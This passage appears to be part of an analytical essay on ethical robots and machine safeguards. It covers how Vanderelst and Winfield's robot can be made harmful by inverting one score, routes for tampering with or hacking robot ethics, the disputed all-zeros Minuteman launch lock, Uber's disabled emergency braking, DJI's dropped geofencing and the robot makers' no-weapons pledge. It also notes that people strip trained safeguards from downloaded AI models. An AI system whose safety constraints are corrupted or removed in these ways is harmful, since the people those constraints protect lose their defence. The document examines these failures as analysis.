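Vanderelst and Winfield argue that a robot needs the same abilities to help someone as to harm them deliberately. In both cases it has to predict what the person will do and have information about what they want. Anyone who builds a helpful robot has already done most of the work of building a harmful one. If someone puts a minus sign in front of the score, the worst outcome for the player gets the highest score, and the prediction software works as well as before. The better a robot's model of people's weaknesses and desires, the more harm someone could do by redirecting the robot.

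This is convincing within its limits, but the 2018 paper also states that such abilities can "always" be corrupted, which is too broad a conclusion to draw easily from one design. Readers of Winfield's blog objected that the change was easy because the robot's ethics depended entirely on one number. One suggested adding a separate processor, wired directly to the motors, that would stop any movement it predicted would hurt a human. Another, Marius Stücheli, proposed combining the ethical score with a score for effectiveness, so that reversing the result would make the robot incompetent instead of harmful.

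Either design might prevent someone from corrupting the robot by changing one line of code. But a designer with access to all the code could still alter several parts and use the prediction software to cause harm. How easily someone can corrupt a robot depends on its design, but the overlap between the abilities needed to help and to harm is much harder to remove through design.

Outsiders would also struggle to check such a robot by watching it. Vanderelst and Winfield programmed a related robot with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and Nallur notes that validating its ethics takes expensive and careful experiments. In the guessing game, the helpful and aggressive assistants each stand still in half of the conditions. An inspector who saw only trials where the robot stood still could not tell which assistant it was without knowing which button was correct.

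### Three routes to misuse

The 2018 version of the paper adds three ways in which a real robot's ethics might go wrong.

An unscrupulous manufacturer could build in unethical behaviour to exploit customers or gain a market advantage. Vanderelst and Winfield compare this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in the company's diesel cars cut emissions during official tests. They see no technical remedy, but expect manufacturers to be restrained by fear for their reputations and by standards such as BS 8611, the British guide to ethical robot design. Fear for its reputation restrains an arms company less if its customers want the ethical constraints removed.

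Adjustable settings are another route. A user or a support engineer might, by mistake or on purpose, choose settings outside what the paper calls an "ethical envelope". The paper proposes fixing the rules in the code, where neither can change them. Winfield had recently co-written a more permissive position paper, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017). It said that it might be appropriate for users of care robots to adjust the ethics settings, for example to get more privacy, and suggested that the law might fix the settings for driverless cars.

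The position paper also proposed that manufacturers write a robot's ethics in a readable script so that regulators could inspect it. Vanderelst and Winfield give a similar script as an example of something a user might tamper with. Both points are fair, since rules that are easy to read are often easy to edit. Inspectors need permission only to read the rules, but armies need to be able to change some of them.

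Vanderelst and Winfield consider hacking the most serious of the three routes. They imagine an intruder turning a whole fleet of driverless cars into weapons by changing their ethics settings. Someone could also hack cars without explicit ethics, but Vanderelst and Winfield argue that those cars would be much harder to weaponise, because an ethical robot's behaviour depends on a small number of rules. Hacking matters less than the other two routes for conflicts of interest, because a designer or commander who gains from a looser constraint usually has access already and doesn't need to break in. People can likewise remove the safeguards trained into AI models that they download.

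The person who removes a safeguard may not mean any harm. Charisi and colleagues imagine children discovering that driverless cars slow down for them and making a game of it. The delays annoy the passengers, and eventually someone disables the safeguard without giving the children it protected any say.

### Checking the rules against a server

In *The Dark side of Ethical Robots*, a blog post about the experiment, Winfield (2016) proposed that a robot should contact a secure server, which would send back a cryptographic "ticket" to enable its ethics functions. This is meant to stop a robot from running on rules that someone has altered.

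In the 2016 version of the paper, the robot should shut down when the check fails, but in the 2018 version it should switch off only its ethical software and keep running. The 2018 approach is reasonable for the assistant in the guessing game, which stands still unless its ethical software gives it something to do. It would be a bad choice for a weapon with a governor like Arkin's, because the weapon could still fire with the governor off, and an operator could take a forbidden shot just by blocking the connection.

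A weapon that shut down when it lost its radio link would protect civilians better, but an enemy could disable it by jamming the link. Soldiers would have good reason to want the check removed.

Vanderelst and Winfield thought the server feasible but insufficient in both versions of their paper. In 2016 they doubted that it would deter determined hackers or unethical designers, and in 2018 they pointed out that attackers might steal the keys. Both times they concluded that engineering can't solve the problem without regulation and legislation. Another weakness is that whoever runs the server decides which rules count as genuine, so if the armed force using the weapon ran it, they could approve their own changes.

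### Winfield's change of mind

Winfield has changed his mind about ethical robots more than once. He wrote in an introductory book on robotics that robots could not be ethical, but in a November 2013 Robohub post he described his slow conversion "from sceptic to believer". He then built a robot that kept another robot, standing in for a person, from walking into an imaginary hole. In his August 2016 blog post he still held that the benefits of ethical robots "far outweigh the risks", that there might be no choice in some uses, such as driverless cars, and that the task was to make a robot's ethics impossible to hack.

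Eighteen months later, Winfield (2018) wrote in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, "Now I'm not so sure." He had come to believe that, even with strong governance, the risk of someone compromising a robot's ethics cast serious doubt on letting safety-critical robots make ethical decisions. He was discussing the same experiment he had described in 2016, but he had changed his view of how likely people were to misuse the result and how well engineers could stop them.

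His doubts concern explicitly ethical robots, which choose among several actions by evaluating their ethical consequences. He still wants every robot to be implicitly ethical, with a design that makes harm less likely without any such reasoning. In a 2025 talk, published as *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, he gives the blunt plastic knife that comes with an airline meal as an example of implicitly ethical design. He also says that no ethical robots are in real-world use and that there probably won't be any for some years.

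Winfield continued the research. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, which he wrote with Bremner, Dennis and others, describes another robot with a separate ethical layer. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply to critics of the field, he defends such work as a scientific study of moral behaviour, but calls the few lines of code that hold a robot's ethics "a single point of vulnerability".

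His co-authors on that paper are less worried about misuse. Adam Poulsen writes that the possibility of intentional misuse is not a good reason to stop research. Erica Neely, a philosopher, observes that almost any object can be misused. She could drop something heavy on a passer-by, but nobody demands that all objects be light. Her comparison is weaker for a robot that can predict where people will walk. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson argue that unless people insist on ethical constraints, machines will operate autonomously without them. Their argument is most persuasive for machines that are already dangerous, such as weapons.

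### From the guessing game to weapons

Vanderelst and Winfield mention military robots only briefly, and their result applies only partly to weapons. The assistant's ethical software gives it a goal, and reversing that goal makes the robot work against the player. Arkin's governor mostly blocks attacks. If someone had deleted it, the drone in the funeral simulation would have attacked the mourners, but it would not have searched for civilians to kill.

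The robot design that Winfield described in 2013 also started as a veto, which blocked unsafe actions and left the robot's ordinary controller to choose among the rest. He then proposed extending it so that the robot would act to protect people nearby. This extension is the part that someone could turn against those people. One component of Arkin's governor carries a similar risk. Its search for a proportionate attack ranks the options partly by how much they would harm civilians, so reversing that ranking would favour the most harmful ones.

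A commander under pressure has little reason to want the aggressive robot's behaviour, since extra civilian deaths don't usually help a mission. Vanderelst and Winfield note that this behaviour brings no advantage to the robot or its creator. The competitive setting is closer to a conflict of interest, because it gives no weight to the other party's losses.

An invented example shows how little someone might need to change. Suppose a weapon scores each possible strike as

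q = M − wC

where M is the military value, C the expected harm to civilians and w the weight given to that harm. Strike X has a value of 10 and a harm of 4, while strike Y has a value of 8 and no harm. With w = 1, X scores 6 and Y scores 8, so the weapon chooses Y. With w = 0.25, X scores 9 and the weapon chooses X. The weight is still positive, and an inspector would find that the software still counts civilian harm.

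Winfield's doubts about building ethical robots at all do not apply well to weapons. Without its ethical software, the assistant stands harmlessly in the arena. A weapon built without a governor is just as dangerous as one whose governor someone has deleted, so leaving the governor out because someone might delete it would not make the weapon safer. The risk of deletion is still a good reason not to send a weapon anywhere its use would be unacceptable without a governor.

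Vanderelst and Winfield had written the software and could edit it freely. Their experiment shows that the change is easy for people in that position. It would be harder for a soldier with a sealed weapon and no source code. The experiment also cannot show whether anyone with access to a real weapon would choose to make the change.

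## Two earlier cases: Minuteman launch codes and Uber's test car

Two cases from other fields give some evidence of what people do when they can disable a safeguard in a real machine. Neither involves an autonomous weapon. The Minuteman is a nuclear missile that a human crew launches on orders, and Uber's test vehicle was an ordinary Volvo with self-driving equipment added. But each had a built-in safeguard that got in its users' way.

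### Coded locks and the always/never problem

In *Almost Everything in "Dr. Strangelove" Was True* (2014), the journalist Eric Schlosser describes how loosely the United States controlled its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s. Even at the start of 1964, nothing prevented an American bomber or missile crew from using its weapons against the Soviet Union. The United States also kept about 3,000 nuclear weapons in Europe, and few of them had locks. Schlosser writes that there was little to stop officers from Turkey, Italy, Germany and other allied countries from using them without American approval.

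President Kennedy's advisers worried most about the nuclear weapons in allied hands. According to OpEdNews, a task force found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but recommended steps to stop anyone seizing those assigned to other countries' forces. One possible remedy was a "permissive link", later called a permissive action link or PAL, which is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

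In June 1962 Kennedy decided to buy such locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, including those for American forces. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), did not cover the Minuteman, a long-range missile in silos in the United States. According to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials were still waiting for a feasibility report in August 1963 before deciding whether to fit locks to the missile.

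Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the US Air Force that operated the missiles, had a reason to dislike the codes. If a Soviet attack destroyed the headquarters that held them, or the radio links that carried them, crews might receive a valid order to fire and be unable to obey it. A lost code could cause this kind of false refusal in hundreds of missiles at once, whereas a faulty lock would disable only one in a force of 1,000. According to Schlosser, Air Force officers also considered coded switches an insult, because the switches implied that their own people could not be trusted.

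The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying difficulty the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate authority orders its use, and must never go off by accident or without permission. Feaver told a Senate committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017) that steps toward one requirement can make the other harder to meet. Letting junior officers fire on their own authority would make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation with a surprise attack, but it would also increase the risk that one of them fired without good reason. A lock reduces that risk but makes it easier for a surprise attack to prevent retaliation.

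Both requirements are reasonable, and Feaver thinks no balance between them is permanently correct. However, the two kinds of failure have different consequences for the people in charge. SAC existed to make sure that the missiles would fire, so a missile that failed to launch in a war would have been SAC's failure. An unauthorised launch would have harmed the people it hit and everyone killed in the retaliation.

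Feaver also describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from senior leaders give their subordinates more reason to find ways around them, and the leaders may never hear of it. He distinguishes between the lock itself, the rules about who holds the codes, and the reliability of the people who follow those rules. Past reviews of nuclear command found more problems with rules and people than with equipment.

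### Did the Minuteman code consist of zeros?

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and later a nuclear policy researcher, claimed that SAC had found such a way around the locks. In January 2004 he asked Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks on the Minuteman. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential. Blair (2004) writes in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that he then told McNamara that SAC had quietly set the locks to all zeros and that everyone knew the combination. "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged," McNamara said, and asked who had authorised it.

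Blair served in the launch bunkers in the early to mid-1970s. He wrote that the launch checklist required crews to check that nobody had accidentally dialled anything except zeros into the panel. In his view, SAC worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with a real order.

The claim attracted wide attention about ten years later, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The military denied that it had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Enabling a missile unlocks it so that it will accept a launch command. The military added in its reply to Congress, quoted in Commonplace Facts (2020), that a crew must first enable the missile and then, in a separate process, two control centres must command the launch using codes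 that neither centre stores.

Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. A panel in the launch bunker had eight small wheels for dialling in digits. The June 1973 manual gives their setting "under normal conditions" as 00000000. This phrase proves little by itself, because the March 1978 manual also gives a setting for normal conditions, P7P7P7P7P7P7, which was only where the wheels rested until the crew dialled in the real code.

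The launch checklists are stronger evidence. In the 1973 checklist, the crew enabled the missiles by turning a switch, and Blair found no step for entering a code. The 1978 checklist adds step 16A, which requires a crew member to insert an unlock code before turning the switch. On this evidence, a crew in 1973 could unlock its missiles with the wheels still at zero.

Blair also quotes SAC's official history for 1977, which describes how the command ended each launch control centre's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from it. The code must therefore have been in the centres until then. Afterwards, crews received it as part of the launch order.

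The Air Force's denial could still be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to a second panel. If the equipment stored that code internally, the zeros may have been only the wheel positions that released it, and the code itself may have been something else. This is speculation, and even if true it would make little practical difference, because the crew could still open the lock by setting the wheels to zero.

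Both sides had an interest in the answer. The Air Force was defending its reputation. Blair had founded Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, and he chose which pages to quote. He has some support from Schlosser, who wrote that more than one source had told him the code was 00000000 at every Minuteman site.

The evidence is weakest for the 1960s. Press reports said the all-zero code was in use from 1962, but in August 1963 the Pentagon had not yet decided to fit locks, and Schlosser dates coded switches on American missiles and bombers to the early 1970s. Blair's personal experience also begins in the 1970s. It therefore remains disputed whether the code was ever eight zeros. SAC's own historians recorded that until 1977 crews had everything they needed in the bunker to unlock their missiles, which is much harder to dispute.

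### Why the lock began to work in 1977

Blair has given two accounts of why SAC made the change. In 2004 he said that after leaving the Air Force he had lobbied it and, in 1977, co-written an article urging it to activate the locks as a protection against terrorists. "The locks were activated in 1977," he added, which suggests that the campaign worked.

His 2015 account is less flattering to his own campaign and better supported. SAC wanted to save money by employing fewer missile crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one member sleep during a shift. But a safety rule required two people to watch each other whenever they were near the controls. SAC needed a substitute for the second person, and the official history describes the new panel as a way to prevent an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept".

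If that is right, SAC accepted a working lock once the lock served SAC's own aim of reducing the cost of crews. The danger of an unauthorised launch had already existed for years.

Nobody outside SAC seems to have been well placed to discover the problem earlier. McNamara, who had ordered the locks, still believed in 2004 that they had worked. Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2014) describes the engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of nuclear weapons, as "institutionally quite remote" from the Air Force units that handled the weapons. In a review of Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) argues that secrecy kept even presidents and defense secretaries from learning how large the risks were.

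Control over the codes has since moved further from the crews. Major Christopher Picinni, a senior code controller in the Air Force, says the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for today's Minuteman III. A coded lock on an autonomous weapon would need a similar separation between the people who control the codes and the people who operate the weapon.

### How Uber's car handled emergencies

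On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software, belonged to the company's self-driving division. It carried one operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is unusually detailed because Uber gave investigators the car's data.

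The Volvo came from the factory with a system that warned the driver of a collision and braked automatically if the driver did nothing. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber arranged for the system to switch off whenever its own software was driving, and Volvo made this possible.

The two companies gave technical reasons for switching off Volvo's system. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so the two were likely to interfere with each other, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems issued them. These problems were real but solvable, and switching Volvo's system off had saved Uber the work of solving them. By December 2018, Uber had changed its radar's frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority, and both systems then ran together.

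Uber's own software could brake in an emergency, but its engineers had restricted this ability. They defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70 per cent of the force of gravity) or changing the braking force more abruptly than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it did nothing for one second, a pause Uber called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and calculate another path. It also gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator that the pause had begun.

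If the danger remained after that second, the car braked up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision. If a crash was unavoidable, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. The engineers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because of false alarms. A car that brakes violently for a plastic bag is unpleasant to ride in and may be hit from behind. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, which summarises the early findings, gives Uber's aim as reducing "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The worry was legitimate. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the figures don't show how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

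### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors first detected the woman. This is how its software responded:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser scanner, detects an "other" object, which the software assumes is standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane |
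| 2.6 | It reclassifies her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one |
| 1.5 | It classes her as "other" again, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognises a bicycle directly in its path, too late to steer around it, and the one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, the alarm sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |
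| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software also discarded its record of where the woman had been each time it changed its classification of her, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It was not designed to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Operators met such pedestrians often enough for Uber to train for them, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

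A rough calculation, which is not the NTSB's, gives an idea of what braking at the last moment could have achieved. When the pause began, the car was going 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Constant braking reduces a starting speed u to a speed v according to

v² = u² − 2ad

where a is the deceleration and d is the distance. With a = 7 and d = 22, v² is about 372 − 308 = 64, so the car would have hit the woman at 8 metres per second, or 18 mph. That assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. Under Uber's limit on abrupt changes they would have taken more than a second, and the impact speed would have been 30 to 35 mph. Removing the pause alone would therefore have helped only a little. Uber later raised that limit from 5 to 20, which would have brought the impact speed down to a little over 20 mph.

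Volvo's automatic braking system might have done better. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that the system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car would have missed her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and would have hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

Volvo had an obvious interest in this result, and it assumed in its model that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at roughly 43 mph, the system's rated limit for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real XC90 and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. Together, the tests are good evidence that the factory system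 would have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

### Uber's safety culture

Volvo's automatic braking was off and Uber's own was restricted, so Uber relied on the operator to intervene. The NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked away from the road about six seconds before impact and looked back about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

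The NTSB did not blame only the operator. People are bad at supervising a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable, a problem known as automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, a second operator sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events, and could also have noticed a driver watching television. Uber then installed a tablet that made the recording simpler and gave the job to the driver. The company said this let it put more test cars on the road. As with the Volvo system, Uber had a plausible reason for removing the safeguard and also benefited from the saving.

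Nobody at the self-driving division had the sole job of assessing the combined effect of these decisions. The division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, was responsible for both safety and getting the tests done. The NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash.

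Outside supervision was weak too. Federal rules did not require automatic braking, so switching it off did not violate them. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car with a person inside, and the NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash.

Stricter reporting rules are meant to reveal risk, but they can also give companies a reason to loosen safeguards. California requires companies to report every year how often their self-driving systems disengage. Critics quoted by the NTSB point out that a company could improve its figures by making its system disengage less readily, so that it keeps driving in situations where a more cautious system would hand over control.

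### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 in Pittsburgh, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber had removed the one-second pause, and its car would brake hard even if that could only make a collision less severe. The software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing the road anywhere.

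The company also brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It created a safety department separate from the development and testing teams, and any employee could ask for testing to stop. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman.

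Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, which suggests the original fear was exaggerated. But the cars were travelling at 25 mph on a single short loop, so the result can't show how often the same software would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph in Tempe.

### How far the comparison with weapons holds

SAC wanted missiles that were ready to fire, and Uber wanted test cars that drove smoothly. Both aims were defensible, but in each case the safeguard hindered the organisation that could disable it, and the people it protected could not tell whether it was on. Uber's decision is well documented, whereas the evidence for SAC's rests partly on Blair's disputed account. SAC restored its safeguard when a working lock would let it save money, and Uber did so after a death had stopped its testing.

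Army officers at war would recognise SAC's fear of a weapon that fails when they need it. Uber's problem with false alarms is closer to what an autonomous weapon's operator experiences day to day, because a constraint that wrongly blocks a shot every day is a constant irritation, while a real order to launch nuclear weapons may never come.

But a nuclear lock differs from a constraint such as Arkin's governor because it checks whether a crew has received authority to fire and does not assess the target. Once the president's order supplies the code, the crew can launch the missile at a city as easily as at an airfield. Political leaders wanted the lock because it strengthened their control over their own forces. A constraint that protects civilians may have to block a shot that everyone in the chain of command wants, so leaders are less likely to support it.

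Nobody at Uber wanted to hit a pedestrian, and the company lost its permission to test in Arizona because of the death. A commander who overrides a no-fire zone, however, may be trying to hit someone inside it, and may gain from the strike even if civilians die. Investigators are also less likely to discover the override. Police reached the road in Tempe within minutes and the NTSB later obtained the car's records, but after an air strike the wreckage is often in enemy territory and the attacker keeps the data.

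## Civilian drones and robots used as weapons

Uber owned its test cars, so it could restore their safeguards whenever it chose, but a company that sells drones or robots to the public gives up most of that control. DJI, a Chinese company and the world's leading drone maker, has tried to keep its products out of combat with software limits and sales terms. In 2022 it stopped doing business in both Russia and Ukraine, but both armies kept flying its drones.

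### DJI's limits and the war in Ukraine

DJI introduced its no-fly zones in 2013. They rely on geofencing, in which the drone uses GPS to compare its position with a map of restricted areas (Fortune, 2015). According to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, a DJI drone would not take off inside a restricted zone, and would slow down and hover if it approached one from outside. Other software limited how high a drone could climb. The restrictions were mainly meant to keep careless hobbyists away from places such as airports and prisons, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not require them.

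DJI had also imposed no-fly zones in Iraq and Syria after Islamic State fighters began arming its drones, according to Tom's Guide's *Ukraine asks DJI to make country 'no-fly' zone for Russian-operated drones*.

Ukraine was a harder case because both sides used DJI's products. Gordon (2022) reported in *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* that Ukrainians used the company's drones to follow Russian convoys and that Russian forces used them for surveillance in combat. In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked DJI to block every drone bought and activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon.

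DroneDJ's *What DJI said in response to Ukraine's request to block Russians* (2022) contains both Ukraine's letter and DJI's reply. DJI said that it could not identify a user's location and had no flight data unless users submitted it. It said it would draw a no-fly zone around the whole country if Ukraine formally asked, but that the zone would apply to every DJI drone there, "no matter who is flying them", and would not affect a drone until its user updated the map.

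This offer was of almost no use to Ukraine. A geofence restricts drones by location, so it cannot distinguish an invader's drone from a defender's, and this one would have grounded only the drones of people who installed it.

Another of DJI's safety features put pilots in danger. Its drones broadcast their position to receivers called AeroScope, which can also show where the pilot is standing. This can help airport police find a pilot, but it can also help an artillery crew target one. Fedorov said that Russian forces were using AeroScope to find Ukrainian pilots and fire on them. DJI replied that users could not turn the broadcast off, and that this was one more reason not to take its drones to war. Soldiers therefore had a reason to tamper with their drones even if they had no wish to harm civilians.

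In April 2022, DJI restated that it does not sell products for military use, does not service drones it has identified as military, opposes attaching weapons to its drones and refuses to modify its products for armies (DJI, 2022). Its dealers promise not to sell to customers who "clearly plan" a military use, but this wording does not cover customers who don't mention their plan.

Five days later DJI suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine. Its announcement gave no reason beyond a review of "compliance requirements in various jurisdictions". A spokesperson told Gordon that the company wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat, while Caixin's *Drone-Maker DJI Temporarily Stops Doing Business in Russia and Ukraine* (2022) adds that the review covered China's export control law. DJI also had a commercial reason, because MediaMarkt, Europe's largest electronics retailer,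 had taken its products off the shelves a month earlier. DJI may have had all these motives. A company that sells mostly to civilians can gain more from being seen to keep a constraint than it loses in military sales.

The suspension did not keep DJI's drones out of the war. A year later, NPR (2023) reported that a researcher, Greenwood, had examined more than 1,000 cases of drone use and could identify the model in half of them. More than half of the identified drones were DJI's. One photograph shows a Ukrainian soldier attaching grenades to a DJI Mavic 3 in Bakhmut. Ukraine's forces bought 4,000 Mavics in one April and another 4,200 later, according to DroneDJ's *Despite DJI's opposition, Ukraine keeps buying thousands of its drones*. In November 2022, DJI acknowledged that "we cannot influence how our drones are being used once they leave our control".

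Some users in the war also removed the software limits from drones they already had. Peacetime pilots want to do the same. *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports DJI's warning about a pirated copy of its flight app that lets drones take off in restricted zones and stop identifying themselves.

The Chinese state may have had more influence over supply than DJI did. In May 2025 President Zelenskyy said that China had halted drone sales to Ukraine and Europe while still supplying Russia, according to DroneXL (2025). A Ukrainian battalion's chief of staff also described restricted shipments. If Zelenskyy was right, these restrictions hurt one side and had little to do with protecting civilians. Ukraine began to replace DJI's Mavic that autumn. Army Recognition's *Ukraine's Indigenous Recon Drones Challenge China's DJI Mavic 3 Across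 the Battlefield* describes the first thousand Ukrainian-made drones of the same class, which are designed to withstand Russian jamming and are outside DJI's control.

### Why DJI stopped enforcing the zones

On 13 January 2025 DJI changed its American no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". A pilot who approaches one now gets an alert in the app and can ignore it. DJI (2025) said the change put "control back in the hands of the drone operators", whom regulators hold responsible for their flights. It had made the same change in several European countries a year earlier.

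DJI defended the decision in a second article that week. No regulator had made geofencing compulsory in more than ten years. Regulators had preferred other measures, such as Remote ID, a kind of electronic number plate that a drone broadcasts in flight. DJI's map also differed from the FAA's in places. A pilot with instant official approval to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request, which could hold up a rescue team. DJI reported no evidence of increased risk in Europe and denied any political motive.

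The delays were false refusals, and DJI was right to want fewer of them. Its claim that the system had "always been an educational" tool is less convincing, because the system stopped drones from taking off. DJI could have kept the zones and unlocked them automatically for anyone with FAA approval. Instead, it dropped enforcement altogether, which saved it the work of reviewing applications and left the pilot with more of the blame for a bad flight.

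Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He expected its removal to matter most for pilots who know little about restricted airspace. Less than a week before DJI announced the change, one of its drones had reportedly hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. Commercial UAV News disputed the argument that Remote ID makes enforcement much easier, citing technical limits and older drones that probably don't comply. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* identifies drones under 250 grams as another gap, because DJI's zones had previously covered them too.

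Some members of Congress wanted to take the decision about geofencing away from DJI. In August 2025, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Self, 2025) proposed requiring it in every DJI drone, and a Senate text (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have had the FAA set standards for the technology. The FAA's approach, set out in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule*, is to use Remote ID to trace pilots who enter restricted sites and to punish them. That can work in a country with police and courts, but it would do little to protect people living near a front line.

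### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six companies tried to set an industry-wide constraint with an open letter pledging not to weaponize robots. The signatories were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree (Crowe, 2022, *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*). They were reacting to online videos of people strapping guns to legged robots, including some of the signatories' own products.

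In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the companies make four commitments:

- They will not weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that makes advanced robotics possible.
- They will not support others in doing so.
- They will review customers' intended uses carefully "when possible".
- They will explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

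The signatories add that they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The letter does not provide for inspectors, penalties or the expulsion of companies that break their word. The signatories acknowledge that their commitment is not enough and ask policymakers to prohibit misuse.

The companies' interests mostly favour their pledge not to arm their robots. They hope to sell robots to factories and eventually to households, and they write that armed robots would damage public trust. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said much the same to Axios. These interests make the pledge believable, but it depends on civilian customers remaining more valuable than military ones.

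Unitree, a Chinese company, has had the most trouble with the pledge. In July 2022, before it signed, a video showed one of its four-legged robots firing a weapon. Military Times (2022) reported that a Russian hoverbike manufacturer had apparently fitted the gun. In an update to its copy of the pledge, Michigan Tech (2022) mentions another video, in which a drone drops off a robot dog with a machine gun on its back. Michigan Tech attributes that robot to an unnamed Chinese company, so the video is not evidence that a signatory broke the pledge.

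In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers using a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. Observers thought it was a Unitree model, but Unitree has said it does not sell to the Chinese military. Both may be right, since an army can buy an ordinary robot from a dealer and add the rifle itself. Unitree would then have kept its promise not to arm its robots, though a stricter review of customers might have prevented the sale.

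Boston Dynamics and ANYbotics both publish the pledge on their websites, but it does not bind competitors. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs for the military, had shown one carrying a rifle at a trade fair in 2021 and did not sign. Foundation, a newer American company, has openly sought military customers for its humanoid robots. The pledge protects the signatories' reputations more reliably than it protects potential victims, because buyers who want armed robots can go to companies like these.

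### How jamming changes human approval

Ukraine depends on drones for most of its firepower. In October 2025 OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, attributed nearly 85 per cent of the Russian targets destroyed at the front and 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties to drones. A pilot usually flies an attack drone by watching its camera feed and sending commands over a radio link, which jammers drown out with noise. The link tends to be weakest at the end of the attack, when the drone drops low behind trees and buildings and nears the enemy's jammers.

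Somebody has to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact with its pilot. DJI says it was the first to sell drones that fly home by themselves. This would be the cautious choice for an attack drone, but the enemy could then cancel strikes with a cheap jammer. Requiring the pilot's approval is meant to protect people from mistakes, but it would also make the weapon easier for the enemy to disable.

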